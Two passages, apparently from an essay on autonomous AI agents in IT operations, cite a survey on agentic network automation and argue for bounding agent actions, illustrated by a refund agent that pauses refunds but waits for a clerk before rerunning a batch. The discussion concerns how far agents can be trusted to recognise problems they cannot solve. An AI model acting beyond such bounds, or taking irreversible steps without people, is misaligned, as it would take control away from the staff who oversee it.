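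TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports that in a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals about AI in network operations, 28.5% said they used it for autonomous actions, up from about 20% in earlier surveys. An analyst quoted in the article expects companies to remove people eventually because they slow everything down. An engineering director at the consultancy Booz Allen advises keeping every action bounded and reversible.

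Tane's proposal depends on the agent recognising a problem it can't solve, and the evidence on discrimination gives little reason to rely on that. Limits on what the agent may do reduce the danger even when it doesn't recognise such a problem. If payments fail at three in the morning, the refund agent could diagnose the fault and pause refunds, which a clerk can resume at nine, but it should wait for her before rerunning the batch.
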